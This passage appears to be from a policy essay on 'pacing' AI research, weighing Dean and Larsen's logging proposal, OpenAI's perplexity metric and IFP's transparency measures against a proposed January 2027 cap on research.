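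The policy analyst Anton Leicht raises a more basic problem in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), where he writes that nobody knows what pacing means or how to do it. He warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version if no one works out a better one first. He published this a day after Dean and Larsen's proposal, though not as a reply to it. Their plan at least specifies what companies would log, publish and have to give up. OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, would track the results of research instead of its inputs. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how its perplexity has improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. Companies could report this without logging every job, but a regulator who saw the figure improve too quickly would still have to find out which machines were used to achieve it.

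Audited reports could be useful even if no government ever imposes a cap. The think tank IFP has proposed 23 measures to prepare for AI that does much of AI research itself, including more transparency from companies. It wants near-term policies to be worthwhile even if such AI never arrives, and to avoid putting careful companies at a disadvantage. Audited reports would probably meet both conditions if every large developer had to publish them, and would also help investigators after an accident. A cap from January 2027 would be harder to justify by those standards, since companies would lose research time even if the danger turned out not to be real.
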